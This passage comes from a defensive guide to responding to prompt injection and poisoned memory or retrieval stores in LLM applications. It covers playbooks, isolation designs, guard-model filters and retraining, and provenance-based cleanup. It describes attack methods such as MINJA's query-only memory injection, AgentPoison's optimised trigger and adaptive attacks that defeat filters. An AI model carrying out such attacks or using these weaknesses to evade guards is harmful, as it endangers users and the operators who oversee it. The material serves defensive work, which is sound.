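2. If it finds an injection, the responder determines which of the three carried it.
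3. For user input, the responder suspends the session and a person reviews the prompt history. For web content, the responder re-scores the retrieved documents, applies stricter validation or removes the harmful passage. For agent configuration, the responder takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
4. On every branch, an alert with the trace of events then goes to the security operations centre, the team that monitors the organisation's systems.
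5. The responder records the full details in an incident register, and the playbook ends.

The branching makes sense because each response acts on the place where the text came in. It avoids shutting the system down for everybody over one user's bad prompt, or pointlessly suspending one session after another when the configuration is compromised.

The coded steps do not include copying the evidence, even though the framework's main text calls for "forensic copies before containment". On the web branch, a responder could remove the harmful passage before anyone has saved it, and the register entry comes too late to recover it. An organisation that adopts the playbook should add a copying step before any step that deletes or resets material. CoSAI's separate playbook for poisoned memory comes closer to this. The responder suspends access to the memory, sends analysts a snapshot, and only then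 deletes entries.

CoSAI's playbook has other gaps. Scanning for known templates will miss a reworded injection, and the playbook then ends as if there had been no attack. The responder must pick a single route, even though an attacker can both plant a document and type prompts designed to retrieve it. None of the branches disables a tool or revokes a credential, so an API key the model had already revealed would still work after the session ended. CoSAI also sets no condition for reopening the session or restarting the agent.

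Software could not run the sample as written. CoSAI presents it alongside CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that security programs can execute. But the sample's steps contain descriptions but no commands, and it uses a "decision" step that CoSAI does not list among the standard's step types. The sample is best read as a diagram of the choices, which each organisation has to connect to its own controls.

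### Why quarantining a session leaves a poisoned document in use

Suspending a conversation after a strange reply achieves very little if the cause is a poisoned document in a shared retrieval store. The session contains only a copy of the harmful passage, and the search can fetch another copy.

Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day, and its search returns the poisoned page in 2 per cent of them, or about 20. Suspending the session in which somebody noticed the attack does nothing about the other 19, or about the 20 or so that follow the next day. Blocking the user is no better, because the user only asked a question.

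Re-scoring, the response that CoSAI gives for web content, acts on the document instead. The search scores each passage on how well it matches the question. A re-ranking step then adjusts these scores, for example by marking down passages that contain instructions or come from unfamiliar sites, and the application adds the top few passages, say five, to the prompt. A poisoned passage that falls from third to ninth is therefore left out.

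A marked-down passage may return to the top five when somebody asks about a subject that only a few documents cover, because it has little competition. Blocking the document by its identifier avoids this, as long as the block covers every passage that the application split it into. For retrieval systems, CoSAI also recommends quarantining the data source, which holds back everything from the same site or folder. This is useful when responders suspect there are more poisoned pages than they have found, but users also lose the harmless material from that source. Blocking the address of a page on the open web won't stop the attacker from publishing the same text at another address.

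The page's text remains in the contexts of sessions that retrieved it before the block, so responders have to suspend or reset those sessions too. They should block the page first, because otherwise new sessions will retrieve it while responders are suspending the others. They should then use the logs to find the sessions that retrieved it, and suspend or reset them. Shared caches may also hold answers based on the page and need to be cleared separately.

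### Separation built in advance

Designed separation applies to every session, including those in which no one has noticed an attack, whereas quarantine is an emergency action against a session or document that someone already suspects. Applications need this separation between users, and between untrusted data and the agent's decisions.

To separate users, the application attaches an identity to each request and loads only the memories and documents that user may see. An injection in one user's session then can't read another user's data or write to another user's memory. Separating users doesn't protect them from harmful text in their own mailboxes.

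That kind of protection requires separating untrusted data from the agent's control flow, its sequence of decisions about what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and propose six designs for agents that do less. Two of these designs illustrate the trade-off between protection and capability.

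In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write an email to the boss's address. The software carries out those two calls and refuses any others. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a call that deletes files, because the model chose the calls and the recipient before reading the entry. The entry can still alter the body of the email, so the boss may receive a false schedule. The pattern also doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request.

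The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. People often want an assistant to do things like open a colleague's email and carry out the tasks listed in it. This agent couldn't do that, because it would need to know the tasks before opening the email.

The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to the programmer Simon Willison, splits the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's instructions and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text never reach it. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between them. If the user asks the agent to reply to an address in a document, the quarantined model finds the address and the orchestrator stores it under a label such as `$VAR$`. The privileged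 model then requests an email to `$VAR$`, and the orchestrator fills in the real address only when it makes the call.

Those instructions can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, in which case the email goes to the attacker. The barrier that provides the protection also makes the system less useful, because the privileged model can't judge whether a complaint is serious or a contract clause is unusual without reading it. Developers can let the quarantined model return answers in a strictly limited form, such as a number or a yes or no, which can't contain an instruction. This works for sorting invoices but not for tasks that depend on the details of a document. Each task also needs additional model calls, which make it slower and more expensive.

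Testing by Wang and colleagues suggests that these losses are substantial. They built a benchmark of five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on something it reads along the way, such as a configuration file, and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong protection, usefulness and short delays. Defences that restrict an agent's actions could enforce firm limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run as the unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Wang and colleagues also argue that older benchmarks overstated how well isolation works, because the user's prompt usually specified the whole task, so an agent could ignore its surroundings and still succeed.

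Whether these patterns are worth using therefore depends on the application. A chatbot that looks up orders and resets passwords can follow a fixed plan and lose almost no usefulness. A general office assistant would lose much of what its users value, so its operator has to rely more on limited permissions and fast switches. Developers can't add either pattern during an attack, because both require rebuilding how the agent makes decisions. If an agent already follows a fixed plan, the logged plan lists every tool that a document it read could have caused it to use, so responders know which tools to check and can leave the others running.

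## Filtering prompts and outputs

A filter inspects text passing through the application and blocks, removes or flags anything that looks like part of an attack. It affects only the people whose text it blocks, while disabling a tool affects everyone who uses it. Filtering is therefore attractive when attackers keep opening new accounts, or when the business depends on the tool they are misusing.

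During an incident, responders can write a text rule that matches the attack they have seen, which takes minutes. They can change an existing guard model's blocking threshold, which takes perhaps an hour with testing. They can also retrain the guard model on examples of the attack, which takes most of a day even with automation. None of these removes a poisoned document from the store.

### Where a filter sits and how much delay it adds

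An application can check text at four points, using a text rule or a guard model at any of them. The delays are estimates based on how such applications usually work.

| Position | Text inspected | Added delay and computation | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | What the user typed or uploaded | One check before the reply starts | Instructions in documents the application fetches |
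| Retrieved text | Passages, web pages, emails, tool results | One check per item; stored documents can go through it in advance | Attacks typed by the user |
| Tool arguments | The recipient, address or query in a proposed call | Under a millisecond for a fixed list, longer for a guard model | Harmful text in the reply |
| Output | The reply to the user | A wait for the whole reply, or repeated checks as the model writes | Actions already taken through tools |

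An application can hold back the model's reply until the guard has finished checking it, but the user then waits longer. If the application shows the reply as the model writes it, the guard can stop the rest, but the user has already seen the beginning.

A text rule needs almost no computation. A guard model is usually a language model itself, and the computation it needs grows with its size and the length of the text. *AprielGuard* (ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, 2025) compares several guards. The smallest, Llama Prompt Guard 2, has 86 million parameters. The AprielGuard model has 8 billion, so it needs roughly 90 times as much computation per token.

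The small model can read only 512 tokens at once, so the lab split longer texts into overlapping pieces and used the highest score among them as the score for the whole text. This makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. A 10,000-token document yields about 20 pieces, and if each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the guard would flag about 18 per cent of harmless documents of that length.

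When a guard flags one retrieved passage, the application should drop that passage and keep the others. Wang and colleagues found that only six of the 41 published defences they surveyed worked at the level of a segment or a single token, while eight rejected the entire context.

### A text rule written during the incident

Responders usually write such a rule as a regular expression, a pattern that describes a family of strings, such as every email address at one domain. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward contracts to an address at `example.net`. One rule can block any email to that domain, and another can drop retrieved passages that contain the instruction's distinctive wording. The first rule is stronger because it works however the attacker phrases the instruction, although the attacker can still switch to another domain.

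*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) automated writing these rules. A language model received examples of a jailbreak, along with variants generated by another model, and proposed a regular expression for each. A program then checked that the expression matched the example, matched none of a set of harmless prompts and ran quickly enough. If the expression failed, the model received the reason and tried again, up to five times. Given one observed example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, this method produced rules that cut the success rate of further attacks of those kinds more than fifteenfold. The rules were much less effective against altered versions of the jailbreaks.

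Responders who write a rule by hand should run the same checks, using a day's saved prompts as the harmless set. The speed check matters because a badly written regular expression can take exponentially long on some inputs and stall the application.

Rules work best when responders know exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract embedded secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, run on each reply before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can easily detect a known secret, but it can't recognise a misleading summary in the same way. It also can't stop data from leaving through a tool.

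### Rules written into the system prompt

Responders can also add a rule to the system prompt that tells the model to refuse certain requests. The model has to apply the rule itself and no separate program inspects the text, so this isn't strictly a filter. The rule takes minutes to deploy but adds tokens to every request. At a million requests a day and the price assumed earlier, three dollars per million tokens, a 200-token rule costs 600 dollars a day.

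In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how well such rules hold in a concert-ticket application they had built. Its assistant has a single tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The same server runs an administrative interface that the assistant can reach but outsiders can't. In four direct scenarios, the attacker asked the assistant to probe the server's internal ports, read user records, delete data, or make a change that returns no visible answer. In the indirect scenario, the attacker hid the request in a concert review, and an ordinary user then asked about the concert.

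Without protective rules, at least one direct scenario succeeded against five of the seven models. The researchers then listed the permitted addresses and events in the system prompt and told the model to refuse anything else, which stopped all four direct scenarios on every model. In the indirect tests, successful attacks on GPT-oss 120B fell from five in ten to none, but those on Llama 3.3 70B rose from six in ten to all ten. No indirect attacks succeeded against the other five models, with or without the rules.

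These results show that the same rule can fail completely on one model and work on another. The rise for Llama doesn't prove that the rule made the model more vulnerable, because the researchers also added a false notice to the review when testing the protected version, saying that the list of permitted addresses had grown. They also ran all ten trials in one conversation, so earlier successes may have influenced later ones.

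Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian treat prompt rules as a first guardrail and put the lasting fix in code, where it works regardless of what the model writes. In their fix, the model names an event, the application builds the web address itself, and network rules block requests to internal addresses.

### Changing a guard model's threshold

A guard model typically gives each text a score, such as an estimated probability that it is an attack, and the application blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks more attacks but also more harmless texts, and requires no extra computation. Some guards offer a choice of modes instead. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy in which responders can describe the new attack.

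A new threshold helps only if the guard already gives the attack a higher score than ordinary traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the guard LlamaGuard-8B on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each. The guard blocked 72 per cent of the plain prompts, but only 50, 20 or 12 per cent of the disguised versions, depending on the disguise. If a guard scores an attack no higher than a request for a recipe, any threshold low enough to catch the attack will also block the recipe request.

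### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an application handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its guard detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. It therefore catches 95 attacks and misses five, but it also blocks 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or 9,999. The share of blocks that are correct is:

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent

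More than 99 in 100 blocks therefore affect harmless prompts. This happens because attacks are rare, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes across almost a million prompts. Better detection barely helps, since even if a guard caught all 100 attacks, only 1 per cent of the prompts it blocked would be attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to almost 9 per cent.

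Responders can raise the share of correct blocks much further by running the guard only on the kind of request the attack uses. Suppose the logs show that all 100 attacks arrive in web pages and try to send email, and that only 2,000 requests a day, including the attacks, involve both web pages and sending email. With the same error rates, the guard still catches 95 attacks but blocks only 19 of the 1,900 harmless requests. About 83 per cent of its blocks are correct, and it checks one five-hundredth as many requests as before.

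The narrower filter depends on responders correctly identifying which routes the attacks use. If 20 of the attacks use another route, the filter never inspects them and catches 76 instead of 95. The false-alarm rate may also be higher on the filtered route, because harmless requests that combine web pages and email look more like the attack than most prompts do. Responders should measure that rate on saved traffic from the same route.

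They can also send flagged prompts to a second guard and block only the prompts that both guards flag. If the second guard has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the two would block about 90 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, so 47 per cent of blocks would be correct. Guards trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

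### Retraining the guard on observed attacks

Peng and colleagues introduced rapid response, in which developers retrain a guard on a few observed attacks, as an alternative to seeking one that withstands every attack from the start. Their most effective method has four steps:

1. Collect at least one successful example of each new kind of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model attempt 1,000 variants of each kind, using the same technique to ask for other harmful things.
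3. Fine-tune the guard (train it further) on the examples, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Adjust the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

They tested this on GPT-4o and two small open models, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions. The variants contributed much of the improvement. Without them, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3 per cent with all 1,000 attempts.

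Of the five methods tested, including the text rules, retraining also had the smallest effect on harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that supplied harmless prompts for both training and testing. The guard might refuse more harmless prompts in an application's own traffic.

Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review would identify harmful replies, and they caution against relying on it alone where a single harmful output could cause substantial damage. They tested only jailbreaks, so their figures don't apply to instructions hidden in documents.

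Yang and colleagues automated the detection of new attacks with a guard of 137 million parameters. The guard measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and updates itself on those that are unusually far away. It needed a median of two updates, and at most 38, to reach its best protection against each new kind of jailbreak. Afterwards, its median F1 score on familiar prompts was still 85 per cent. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower F1.

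Attacks in ordinary-looking language can avoid triggering an update to AdaptiveGuard. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on two kinds of misinformation, and it never updated because nothing in the prompts looked unusual. In their own system, which updates the commercial guard of the Chinese security company Sangfor, people confirm each new threat before retraining begins, which also makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data.

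One round takes about 16 hours. Staff spend two hours confirming the threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training texts in five hours, the system spends three hours checking them and selecting which to use, and training takes six hours on eight H100 processors. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed another eight hours of corrective training. Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly.

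Retraining reduced false alarms as well as missed attacks. In a test on role-play prompts, Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful ones but blocked 66.9 per cent of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7 per cent of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7 per cent of the harmless ones. On prompts about gambling, detection rose from 42.6 to 98.9 per cent and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 1.5 per cent. These figures come from the system's own developers, who built each test around one threat, so the figures are not error rates for all traffic. The system can't yet handle attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

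Even 16 hours is far longer than OWASP's example target of 15 minutes for containing a critical incident. Responders therefore need a text rule or some form of isolation to contain the attack while the new guard is being trained. They should also test the guard on earlier attacks before releasing it. Sangfor's system releases a version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

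### Measurements from production

Anthropic has published measurements of the guards that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of these guards raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 user conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

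In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs and had testers try to defeat each one. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production requests refused |
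|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate guards for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small guard, then a larger one for flagged requests | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a guard combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the savings come from reserving the expensive check for suspicious requests. In the third design, the small guard costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes about 10 per cent of requests on to it. Together they cost about 43 per cent as much as running the larger guard on everything (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43). More efficient models and software account for the rest of the saving.

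The probe in the fourth design is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. A probe and a guard also share fewer mistakes than two guards do, which makes the combination more accurate. Only an organisation that runs the model can read those numbers, so a deployer using a provider's model would usually depend on the provider for such a probe.

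Anthropic tested the fourth design on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the guard scored requests without affecting users. At its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the guard would block 500 prompts a day in the earlier example of a million prompts. Even if 95 of those were attacks, about four in five blocks would be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which overstates the benefit of the new design. Their own version of the last-generation system already refused only 0.073 per cent, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. The ranking by jailbreaks is also uncertain, because it rests on one successful jailbreak against the final design and two against the second. All these figures concern one narrow subject, so they are weak evidence of how well a guard would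 do the different task of recognising any hidden instruction in any document.

### How long a filter holds

Attackers change their approach when a filter stops them, and a test with a fixed list of attacks misses this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after seeing how the defence responded. The defences included specially trained models as well as filters. For each defence, the researchers recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful revised one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, these rates averaged 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for revised ones.

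Some filters have done better. *PromptArmor* (2025), which uses a language model to screen an agent's input, reported low attack success and few false alarms even after an automated attacker had optimised its prompts against the filter. Its developers tried only one such attack method, so this is weaker evidence than tests against several would be. Participants in the *LLMail-Inject* challenge (2025) could keep revising their attacks on an email assistant, but filters blocked many attempts that had got the model to call the email tool as the attacker wanted.

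Responders can slow attackers' adaptation to filters. The application should give the same brief message for every block, because attackers who learn which rule they triggered know what to change. Tighter rate limits on accounts that repeatedly trigger blocks also help.

A filter can limit the harm from an attack while developers work on a lasting repair, even if attackers will eventually get past it. Suppose planted reviews affect 20 sessions a day, and developers need three days to move the check on web addresses into code. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of these attacks would reduce the number of affected sessions over those three days from 60 to three. If the attacker got past it after two days, the total would be 22, just over a third of the total without the filter.

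If one successful attack can do serious harm, such as making an irreversible payment, even three affected sessions are too many, and responders should disable the tool until the repair is ready. If they rely on a filter instead, they should give each emergency rule an owner and an expiry date, because an old rule keeps blocking harmless text after the attack has ended. Before removing the rule, they should test the repair on a copy of the system with the filter switched off, because the filter may otherwise block the attack before it reaches the repaired part.

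## Cleaning up memories, documents and saved outputs

Isolation and filtering leave the attacker's text in storage. A model that has read a poisoned document may also have written memories, summaries and emails based on it, and any of these can carry the attacker's instructions into later sessions even after someone deletes the document. Cleanup means finding all these items, deciding which are harmful, and deleting or correcting those.

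Responders need provenance records, which show where an item came from and which later items the application made from it. Searching for the attacker's wording isn't enough, because a model often rephrases what it reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list retrieval that preserves provenance as an open problem in the field, so responders can't assume an application keeps provenance records.

### Following the trail from one document

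For each stored item, a provenance record should hold an identifier, the time, the session that wrote the item, and the identifiers of the documents and memories in that session's context. Responders can then work through these steps:

1. Start from the harmful item. If the model wrote it, look up what that session had read and work back to the text that came from outside. Quarantine that text, so that the application no longer retrieves it.
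2. List every session whose context contained the text.
3. List everything those sessions saved after reading it, and quarantine that too.
4. Treat each item on the list as a new starting point, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round finds nothing new.
5. Review the quarantined items, and delete, correct or release each one.
6. Rebuild the affected parts of the search index and clear the stored answers.

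Suppose a supplier's price list contains a hidden instruction to give customers a false bank account number, and the logs record 40 sessions that retrieved the list. Deleting the list would not remove the 12 memory entries and 25 saved outputs that those sessions wrote. The saved outputs are ten cached answers, six support tickets, five summaries, three emails, and a code change that puts the false account number into an invoice template.

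The second round is a search for sessions that loaded any of the 12 memory entries. Suppose it finds nine sessions that never retrieved the price list but wrote four more summaries. With these included, there are now 41 items to check. A search for sessions that retrieved the price list would have missed all four summaries.

A provenance link shows only that the session read the price list before writing the item. Many of the 40 users may have asked about delivery times, and a memory from such a session might record only a preference for short answers. Reviewers therefore release the harmless items and delete the harmful ones. If a summary is useful apart from one false line, regenerating it from clean sources is safer than editing it, because the instruction may have affected other lines too. At five minutes per item, reviewing the first 37 items takes about three hours.

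The list can also grow quickly. If each suspect item reaches three later sessions and each session saves one new item, tracing from a single item adds 243 items in the fifth round alone. Responders can limit this by reviewing each round before they trace the next, since an item with no trace of the attack can't pass it on. But if a reviewer wrongly clears an item, everything made from it goes unchecked too. For an agent that can make payments, it's safer to quarantine the whole list first and review it afterwards.

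### How poison moves from one memory to another

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that tracks poisoned text through an agent's memory. Each test adds a malicious instruction to one tool result, then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks while the attacker does nothing more. The benchmark contains 155 task sequences and supports five open-source memory systems, which store information as extracted facts, linked notes, graphs or other structures. All five were susceptible, though the effects varied considerably.

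The benchmark separates two ways the instruction can return. In persistence, the agent retrieves the entry it wrote in the first session. In propagation, the agent writes the instruction into a new or previously harmless entry during a later session. For example, an agent might retrieve a false preference for forwarding invoices to an outside address, forward one, and then save a record of doing so. If responders delete only the false preference, the agent can still retrieve the record of the forwarded invoice and repeat the action.

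Yang and colleagues classify the copies as exact, transformed or fragmented. A text search finds the exact copies but can miss reworded or partial ones.

They identify the original entries by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the agent read the instruction. Responders can do the same when an application has kept snapshots but no provenance records. The comparison lists every entry that changed between the two snapshots, so it works best if few other sessions wrote to the memory in that time.

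The benchmark also leaves retrieved memories out of the material it passes to the memory system after each session, so the system can't copy old entries into new ones. Developers could do the same in their own applications. This wouldn't stop propagation through the agent's actions, such as the forwarded invoice, because the record of those actions still goes into memory.

### How little poison an attack needs

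Two published attacks show what responders may have to find. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user with no direct access to the agent's memory. The paper assumes that all users share one memory, from which the agent retrieves records of similar past questions as examples of how to reason. The attacker asks ordinary questions with a false claim attached, such as one that leads the agent to use another patient's data, and the agent saves its own misdirected reasoning. The attacker shortens the claim with each query until the saved record pairs a normal-looking question with harmful reasoning.

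Dong and colleagues used four datasets to test agents that handle medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. For each pair of a victim term and its substitute, they sent 15 attack queries, or 10 for the multiple-choice agent, mixed with 30 to 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2 per cent of attack queries produced the intended record. Later questions about the victim term led the agent to produce the attacker's reasoning in an average of 76.8 per cent of cases. That average ranged from 57.0 per cent on MIMIC-III, a medical dataset, to 98.9 per cent for one version of the shopping agent.

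These memories were small, and size can affect the attack's success rate. On MIMIC-III, the rate fell from 68.9 per cent with 25 harmless queries to 31.1 per cent with 100, though it stayed above 80 per cent on the other two datasets in that test. The figures are therefore a poor guide to a memory that holds many thousands of legitimate records.

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious records, but the results were unreliable. With a prompt written for the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious records on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent and 123 of the 135 on MIMIC-III, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III records.

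Provenance is much more useful here, because every planted record, whatever its wording, comes from an account the attacker used. Responders who identify that account can list all its records, although the attacker may have used several accounts. They also need to trace which later records the planted ones affected. The medical agent in these tests saved every completed query, so in normal use it would save a misdirected answer to a victim under the victim's name.

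The second attack, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), requires more access. The attacker must be able to add records to the memory or knowledge base, and the user's instruction must contain a short trigger phrase. The attacker optimises this phrase so that any instruction containing it lands in a separate region of the embedding space, close to the poisoned records. The search then returns those records in preference to legitimate ones.

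| Agent | Records in the store | Poisoned records added | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Medical records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% |

When the trigger was present, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2 per cent of tests on average, and 62.6 per cent of tests ended in the intended harm, such as a collision in the driving task. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80 per cent, which matches only the retrieval figure. It also gives the share of poisoned records as below 0.1 per cent, which isn't true of the medical agent.

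Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of only 0.74 per cent, so testing an agent on ordinary questions would reveal almost nothing. Spot checks are little better. A reviewer who reads 100 of the driving agent's 23,000 records at random has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing any of the 20 poisoned ones. Missing a single record can be enough to keep the attack working, since Chen and colleagues still achieved a 62 per cent retrieval rate with only one poisoned record.

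### CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory

CoSAI based its sample playbook for memory injection on MINJA. It has seven steps:

1. A program monitors new memory entries for shifts in meaning, duplicates, and reasoning that links unrelated things.
2. If nothing looks suspicious, the playbook ends.
3. If an entry does, the responder suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the current session from users.
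4. The AI security team receives a snapshot of the memory, the trace logs and the suspected chain of attack queries.
5. Analysts study the content of the entries and compare it with earlier, harmless reasoning to confirm the attack.
6. They delete or relabel the harmful records. If the attack changed how the agent plans, they also reset the agent's state or retrain it.
7. They register the incident for later audit.

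The chain of attack queries in step 4 is valuable because it leads to the attacker's account, and from there to records that the monitoring program missed. CoSAI describes the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the MINJA attacker types the queries personally, so a responder who took that description literally might search for a poisoned document and overlook the account.

Relabelling protects users only if the retrieval code excludes records with the new label, so developers have to build that check beforehand. Retraining is rarely the right response to an attack like MINJA, which changes the memory but not the model's weights.

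The playbook has no step for finding what the agent produced from the poisoned entries. In the price-list example, responders who followed it would deal with the 12 memory entries but leave all 25 saved outputs in place. CoSAI's playbooks for AgentPoison and for poisoned tags in a retrieval store add a step to update the search index, but neither has a step to find saved outputs or clear caches. Between steps 5 and 6, an organisation can add a step to trace forwards from each confirmed poisoned entry to the outputs produced from it.

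### Tracing a wrong answer back to the retrieval store

Sometimes responders know that an answer is wrong but not which item caused the error, even if the log lists the passages that the application retrieved. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents itself as the first work on this problem. After a user reports a wrong answer through a feedback button, the paper's program, RAGForensics, retrieves texts in batches and uses a language model to judge which are poisoned.

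Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, compared RAGForensics with their own tool, RAGOrigin. RAGForensics found almost all the poisoned texts in five attacks designed to produce a particular false answer. In four other attacks, designed to make the system refuse to answer, it missed 54 to 87 per cent of the poisoned texts on two datasets, because instructions inside the texts misled the language model judging them. After the researchers removed the texts RAGForensics had flagged, those four attacks still succeeded in 55 to 97 per cent of cases across five datasets.

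RAGOrigin starts from the reported question and answer. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of five to see whether each group reproduces the wrong answer. It stops once at least half the groups tested have not reproduced it, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine. Testing beyond the first group matters because an attacker may have planted spare texts that rank just below the first five. If responders deleted only the texts the application had retrieved, the spare ones would move up and cause the same error.

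The tool then gives each text three scores: its similarity to the question in the embedding space, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how likely the wrong answer is given the text. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and divides the texts into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average as poisoned.

On two datasets of 2.7 and 5.2 million texts, RAGOrigin correctly classified 97 to 100 per cent of the texts it examined across nine attacks, and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Attacks had succeeded 69 to 100 per cent of the time across all five datasets, and removing the flagged texts cut this to 1 per cent or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most 0.04 cents in model fees.

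These results hold only if poisoning caused the wrong answer. The tool always forms two clusters, so it would label some texts as poisoned even if the model had made the answer up. Responders need to rule out a made-up answer first. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report honestly. A malicious user could report a correct answer to get accurate documents removed, which is a good reason to quarantine flagged texts until a person has checked them.

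Each trace covers only one question, so if an attacker has planted texts for 50 questions, responders may need 50 reports to find them all. In the earlier example, RAGOrigin would find the price list but not the 37 items made from it. Finding those still requires provenance records.

### Rebuilding the search index

A retrieval store usually holds a document's original file, the passages the application split it into, and an embedding for each passage. Deleting the file may leave the passages searchable. Responders should first remove the document from the folder or website that feeds the store, or the next automatic import will bring it back. They can then delete its passages and embeddings.

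A corrected document needs new embeddings. In an attack called Poison-RAG, for example, someone changes only the descriptive tags attached to an item, such as a product in an online shop. The item's embedding is partly based on those tags, so the item keeps appearing in the wrong searches even after a person corrects them. CoSAI's playbook for this attack therefore calls for taking the item out of the index, having staff review the tags, and only then generating new embeddings.

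Computing embeddings for one million passages of 500 tokens each would cost only ten dollars at an assumed price of two cents per million tokens. But rebuilding the whole index can take hours, and staff have to test it because searches may return different results afterwards. If responders know which passages the attack affected, they can replace only those. Some databases mark deleted entries and remove them later, so responders should repeat the searches that used to return the poisoned passage.

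### Stored answers and the key-value cache

Responders may hear that they should "clear the cache", but a language-model application often has two very different ones.

A cache of finished answers lets an application reuse them, sometimes for questions that are only similar in meaning to the original. Deleting a poisoned answer from the cache stops the application from serving it to other users.

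In the price-list example, the provenance records identify the ten cached answers, and deleting them leads to at most ten extra model calls if people ask those questions again. Without such records, responders have to empty the whole cache. Suppose the application receives 100,000 requests a day and answers 40 per cent of them from the cache. Emptying the cache could raise model calls from 60,000 to 100,000 a day until it refills, which may slow the service or exceed the provider's limits. Responders should quarantine the poisoned document and memories before clearing the cache, or the model will refill it with poisoned answers.

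The second is the key-value cache. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Providers often also reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text.

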